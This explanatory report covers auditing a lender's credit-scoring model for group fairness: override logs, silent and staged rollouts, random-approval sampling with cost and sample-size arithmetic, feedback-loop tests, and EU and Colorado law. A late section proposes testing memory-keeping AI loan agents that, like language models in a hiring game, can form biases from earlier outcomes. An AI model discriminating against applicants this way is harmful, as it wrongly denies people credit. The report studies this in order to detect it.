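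Galdón-Clavell drew up such a list for Barcelona's employment agency, dividing the process into seven stages and noting what the agency could see at each. The search platform let staff filter candidates by sex and age, and nobody recorded whether they did. An audit of the ranking software alone would not have revealed this. The lender could take the equivalent precaution by storing the score, the recommendation, the officer's decision and the reason for any override.

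### Testing locally, then silently

Next, the lender tests the model on its own recent applicants, because a vendor's test may have covered people with different incomes, in another country, or in a year when fewer people defaulted. The auditor compares the mix of applicants and the repayment rates in each group with those in the training data, then calculates error rates for each branch and type of loan, since pooled figures can hide differences between them.

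The lender can then run the model silently for three months. The model scores every new application, but officers decide without seeing the scores, so its errors don't affect who gets a loan. This shows how the model handles live data, including incomplete forms, and whether it would approve a different mix of people than the officers do.

A silent run cannot show how officers will respond to the scores or how applicants will respond to the decisions. Amsterdam tested its welfare model without consequences for applicants, but the model's bias reversed direction in the live pilot. The lender should therefore start by using the model in a few branches. It could also hide the score from officers for a random tenth of applications. Comparing decisions on those applications with decisions on the rest would show how strongly the model influences officers.

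### Monitoring after launch

After launch, the lender tracks approvals, interest rates, overrides and repayments by group. Repayment is the most informative measure but takes the longest to observe. If a loan runs for 12 months, the lender will have retrained the model about four times before it knows whether the first borrowers repaid, so it needs the faster measures as early warnings.

Each retraining calls for a separate check, in which the auditor scores the same recent applications with the old and new versions. Suppose the new version approves 150 people whom the old one rejected, and rejects 150 whom the old one approved. The overall approval rate stays the same, but if 90 of the newly rejected people and 30 of the newly approved ones belong to the minority, minority applicants lose 60 loans and majority applicants gain 60. If minority applicants submitted 2,500 applications that quarter,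 their approval rate falls by 2.4 percentage points.

The lender should also test the model at fixed intervals, even when nobody has changed it. In Barcelona, the gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates changed greatly over five years, although Galdón-Clavell found no record of retraining.

### Finding the outcomes that the lender never sees

A lender that monitors approvals and repayments can still miss a breach of its own standard. The table shows one year's applications. The lender knows the figures in the first three rows but not those in the last two.

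| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Approved | 24,000 (80%) | 7,600 (76%) |
| Defaulted, among those approved | 2,400 (10%) | 800 (10.5%) |
| Rejected, but would have repaid | 2,400 | 1,200 |
| Wrongful rejection rate | 10% | 15% |

The lender is one and a half times as likely to reject a minority applicant who would repay as a majority applicant who would. Yet its records give little cause for concern, because the impact ratio is 0.95 and the default rates are almost the same.

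The most direct way to discover this is to approve a small random sample of applicants regardless of their scores and see who repays. (A tax office or welfare agency would instead inspect a random sample of cases.) To compare two error rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when the true rates are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For rates of 10% and 15%,

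n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025 ≈ 680

Small differences are much harder to detect. Telling 10% from 12.5% would take about 2,500 people per group.

The 680 must all be people who would repay, because the wrongful rejection rate concerns only them. If 80% of applicants would repay, the lender needs a random sample of about 850 from each group. It would have approved most of these applicants anyway, so the audit adds only 374 loans in total. In this example, 170 of those borrowers repay and 204 default. If the lender earns €100 on a repaid loan and loses €400 on a default, the audit costs about €65,000.

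The lender can do better by using what it already knows about approved applicants. It selects 100 rejected applicants from each group at random, approves them, and weights their results by the chance of selection. If 50 of the 100 minority applicants repay, it estimates that 1,200 of all 2,400 rejected minority applicants would have repaid. Adding the 6,800 approved minority borrowers who repaid gives a total of 8,000, so the wrongful rejection rate is 1,200 / 8,000, or 15%. In this example, this design is about as likely to detect the gap as the larger sample and costs about €35,000.

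### Lenders that have approved people at random

Random approval has been used in practice for longer than most of the methods described here. For *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2007) worked with a South African lender that normally rejected half of its new applicants. Loan officers excluded the rejected applicants they considered far too risky. A computer then randomly selected some of the others for approval. The sample contained 787 people, according to the research organisation Innovations for Poverty Action.

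Officers approved only 53% of the loans the computer selected for approval, because their pay rewarded caution. In a fairness audit, if officers approve only the safest-looking half of a random sample, rejected applicants will look more reliable than they are. If the officers are also more cautious with one group, the comparison between groups will be wrong too. The lender therefore has to make the random decision binding, or at least record every refusal.

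Six to 12 months later, applicants whom the computer had selected for approval were more likely to have kept their jobs, had higher incomes and were less likely to have gone hungry than those it had not selected. They were also more stressed. The extra loans appeared to make money, though J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, notes that they were much less profitable than loans to more creditworthy applicants. The lender charged about 200% a year, which can cover many defaults. A bank with ordinary interest rates should therefore expect to lose money on such a sample.

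*Microcredit in Theory and Practice: Using Randomized Credit Scoring for Impact Evaluation* describes a gentler design at a lender in Manila. A scoring model separated marginal applicants from clearly good and clearly bad ones, and the lender approved the marginal ones with preset probabilities. Both experiments were meant to measure the effects of credit, and the random loans at Monedo were meant to test credit models. They show that lenders can do this kind of sampling, but none of them used it to compare error rates between ethnic groups.

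### Who bears the cost of a random sample

The lender pays for the defaults, and may pass the cost on to other customers. Borrowers who default have a debt and a damaged credit record, which they would have avoided if the lender had followed its model. The lender could limit the harm by keeping the loans small, but people may find a small loan easier to repay, so the lender would learn less about repayment of ordinary loans.

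The burden can also fall unevenly between groups. To get 850 people from each group, the lender must sample 8.5% of minority applicants but only 2.8% of majority applicants. Minority applicants may welcome this when being sampled means getting a loan. If a welfare agency used the same rates for random home inspections, minority applicants would be three times as likely to be inspected without cause, and the audit itself would treat them unfairly. Sampling both groups at 2.8% avoids this, but reaching 850 minority applicants would then take three years.

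Random decisions are unacceptable when one mistake could do serious or irreversible harm, such as releasing someone who is likely to attack a former partner, withholding urgent treatment, or lending to someone who would have to skip meals to repay. EU consumer credit law also limits random approval, because lenders may grant credit only when their assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay. A European lender could therefore probably sample only people close to its cut-off, and the auditor should state that the audit provides no evidence about the people excluded from the sample.

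Some alternatives put nobody at extra risk. For example, the lender can estimate how rejected applicants would have done, and Kozodoi and colleagues found that using such estimates to choose an acceptance rate could raise profits by about 8%. But these estimates rest on assumptions about people whose outcomes nobody saw. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* tested its methods on simulated outcomes for all applicants, based on the pattern of defaults among people who had received loans. The results show how well the methods work if unfunded applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as funded applicants with similar files, but not whether that assumption is true.

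The lender could also compare applicants assigned to strict officers with those assigned to lenient ones, or check whether people it rejected repaid loans from other lenders. The second approach may produce little data. In South Africa, Karlan and Zinman found that rejected applicants did not simply get credit elsewhere.

### Testing for a feedback loop

A gap may grow over time because of the system, or because the economy or the mix of applicants has changed. Three tests can help separate these causes.

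One method is to train two versions of the model. The first is trained on all the lender's records, including repayments on loans that earlier versions approved. The second is trained only on records that predate the model and on records from the random sample. Both should use the same number of records, so that the effect of having more data isn't mistaken for bias. The auditor then tests both versions on people in the random sample whose records were not used in training. If the first wrongly rejects 18% of creditworthy minority applicants and the second 15%, the model's decisions are probably making its data worse. The older records are not neutral either, because officers chose who got those loans.

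The random sample should stay outside the feedback loop for as long as the system runs, because a model can look fair when judged by labels from the previous model even as it gets worse. Such retraining tests come from laboratory research, and their routine use on a working lending system is still only proposed.

The lender can also simulate several years of lending under different assumptions. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) did this with applicants whose credit scores ran from 1 to 10. Methods that corrected unfairness only among people with known outcomes failed to correct it in the whole population. The paper's own method estimated the missing outcomes and could match the fairness of a method given everyone's outcomes. It did so partly by lending to riskier people, and when one setting was too high, it approved so many that the gap between unequally qualified groups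 became large.

That simulation, like Liu and colleagues' earlier one, assumes that a rejection leaves an applicant's score unchanged. The lender should also try versions in which a rejection lowers the score, and others in which a default does more or less damage. If the gap between groups grows in every version, the lender has good reason to act at once, but if it grows in only one, the lender needs to find out whether that version's assumption is true.

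The strongest test compares branches that keep the original model with branches that use the regularly retrained one. Suppose the gap in wrongful rejections grows from 5 to 8 percentage points in the retrained branches and from 5 to 6 in the branches with the original model. Retraining accounts for about two points of the three-point increase, and something else, such as a recession, accounts for the other point.

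The lender must keep separate records for the two sets of branches, which the Los Angeles policing trial did not do for its two methods. The lender also needs enough branches that one factory closure does not decide the result, and it should agree in advance how large a gap would end the test. Customers of the comparison branches may get worse decisions as their model ages. They are also still exposed to any feedback loop that does not depend on retraining, such as loan officers' judgments slowly shifting toward the model's recommendations. Detecting such a loop would require branches that use no model.

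### Agents that remember earlier decisions

Suppose the lender adds an AI agent that chooses between borderline applicants and keeps notes on how earlier loans turned out. The agent could form a bias from those notes without any retraining, as language models did in the hiring game. Testing the agent on single applications would miss this bias, because it depends on the notes from earlier loans.

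The auditor can invent two groups of loan applicants with equally good files and the same true repayment rate. The agent chooses between one applicant from each group 40 times in a row, and after each choice it learns whether the chosen applicant repaid the loan. The auditor then clears the agent's memory and repeats the sequence 100 times.

Averaging results across runs can hide bias. An agent might give 35 of the 40 loans to the first group in half of the runs and 35 to the second group in the other half. Each group would then receive 20 loans on average, even though every run was heavily biased. The auditor should therefore look at the spread of results across runs. If the agent chose at random, each group would get between 14 and 26 loans in about 96% of runs, so many results outside that range would indicate that early chance results were affecting later choices.

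If clearing the agent's memory after each decision removes the imbalance, the memory is responsible. If the agent favors the same group in most runs, it may associate that group's invented name with something, and swapping the names will show whether it does. The auditor should repeat the test with real ethnic groups and more detailed files, because invented groups cannot reveal stereotypes that the model learned in training. Researchers have run the hiring version in the laboratory, but using it to audit working agents is still a proposal.

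### What European law requires

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness (*The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, 2026). The duties were to take effect from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for lending, hiring and the other uses listed in the Act's third annex.

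Three articles bear directly on the lender's audit:

- Article 10 requires the company that develops a system to examine its data for biases that could harm people's rights or lead to illegal discrimination, especially where outputs influence later inputs, and to take measures against them. The data must also take account of the place and setting in which customers will use the system.
- Article 15(4) deals with feedback loops. Developers must eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence future inputs, or reduce it as far as possible.
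- Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime.

As worded on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 15*, the duty on feedback loops covers only systems that "continue to learn" once they are on sale or in use. *It's complicated* (2025) stresses the same limit. A model that updates itself after every loan is clearly covered, but a model that staff retrain every three months may not be, since the developer could describe each version as a new product. A model that never changes can still influence the loan officers whose decisions will train its successor. In a student thesis, *Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination in High-Risk AI Systems*, Deman (2026) argues that the Act leaves a gap for bias that emerges in use.

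If the rule does apply, the auditor can begin with the questions in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026): whether the system learns after deployment, from which inputs, and what prevents poor outputs from feeding later learning. The lender can also plan its retraining in advance. According to *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface*, changes that a developer described in its original assessment do not count as a "substantial modification" under the Act. The plan could include the group comparisons that each new version must pass. That paper's design for controlling changes to credit agents has no such check, because its test data contained no protected characteristics.

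Article 72 requires the developer to monitor the system, but much of the necessary data belongs to the lender. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72* says only that lenders and other users "may" provide it. A lender that builds its own model avoids this problem, and financial institutions can include the monitoring in systems they already run under financial services law. The Commission must publish a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties of lending system developers begin.

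A private lender's model in use before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. The law does not specify whether routine retraining counts as a significant design change. None of the three articles requires random approvals, a particular fairness measure or a comparison group, so a lender could comply without learning its wrongful rejection rate.

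### Technical standards and Colorado's retreat

Two voluntary documents cover more of the audit. Special Publication 1270, issued in 2022 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides bias into systemic, human, and statistical or computational kinds, and warns against treating it as a purely technical problem. IEEE 7003-2024, a standard from an international association of engineers, asks organisations to keep a "bias profile" throughout a system's life, identify the people the system affects, and watch for changes in its data. Both help the lender decide what to document, but neither sets a maximum acceptable gap between groups, so the lender must still choose its own standard.

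Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required more, including reasonable care from companies that built or used high-risk systems and annual impact assessments. On 14 May 2026, before the law took effect, the governor signed a bill that repealed and replaced it. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) says the new law removes the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The remaining requirements are mainly transparency, notice, record-keeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

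The new law applies to automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by x.AI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). Only the state attorney general can enforce it, and penalties can reach $20,000 per violation (ArentFox Schiff, *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*). Good records would make a later audit easier, but the law no longer requires companies to check them for bias.

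### Cost, privacy, false alarms and secrecy

A small lender may not be able to afford all this, but it can start with a list of decision steps, a log of overrides and a comparison of old and new versions, which are cheaper because they require no extra loans. Random sampling is more expensive. To detect a gap of a given size, a small lender needs to sample as many people as a large one does. Several small lenders that use the same model could pool their samples, provided they also check for differences between lenders.

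Testing by ethnic group requires information that many people do not want a lender to have. Article 4a of the EU's amended AI Act lets developers and users of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias when other data are not enough. The National Law Review reports that the EU's data protection bodies wanted this power limited to what is strictly necessary. The article does not require lenders that only use a system to test it for bias. Its safeguards also make some audits harder. The lender may not give other parties access to the data, which seems to rule out sharing them with an independent auditor. It must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, although monitoring works best with a long record. A lender could keep monthly totals for each group and delete the individual records, but it could not then test a new measure on old cases.

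Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If the lender compares five groups with the majority every month at the 5% level, it runs 60 tests a year and should expect three alarms even if no gap exists. Staff who investigate three false alarms a year may start to ignore real ones. If the lender acts only when the same group fails in two consecutive months, and chance affects each month separately, it should expect a false alarm about once every seven years. However, this rule detects real gaps more slowly. A gap that a single test would catch 80% of the time has only a 64% chance of being caught in both of any two consecutive months.

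If a vendor refuses to explain how its model works, the lender can still do much of the audit. Checking approval rates, overrides and random samples requires only the model's outputs, and the auditor can submit pairs of applications that differ in one detail. But the lender cannot reliably tell from outside when the vendor has retrained the model or what data it used. Ragnedda and Ruiu recommend that public bodies write access to change logs, incident reports and independent testing into their contracts, and a private lender could demand the same. Its best chance is before it signs, while the vendor still wants the sale.
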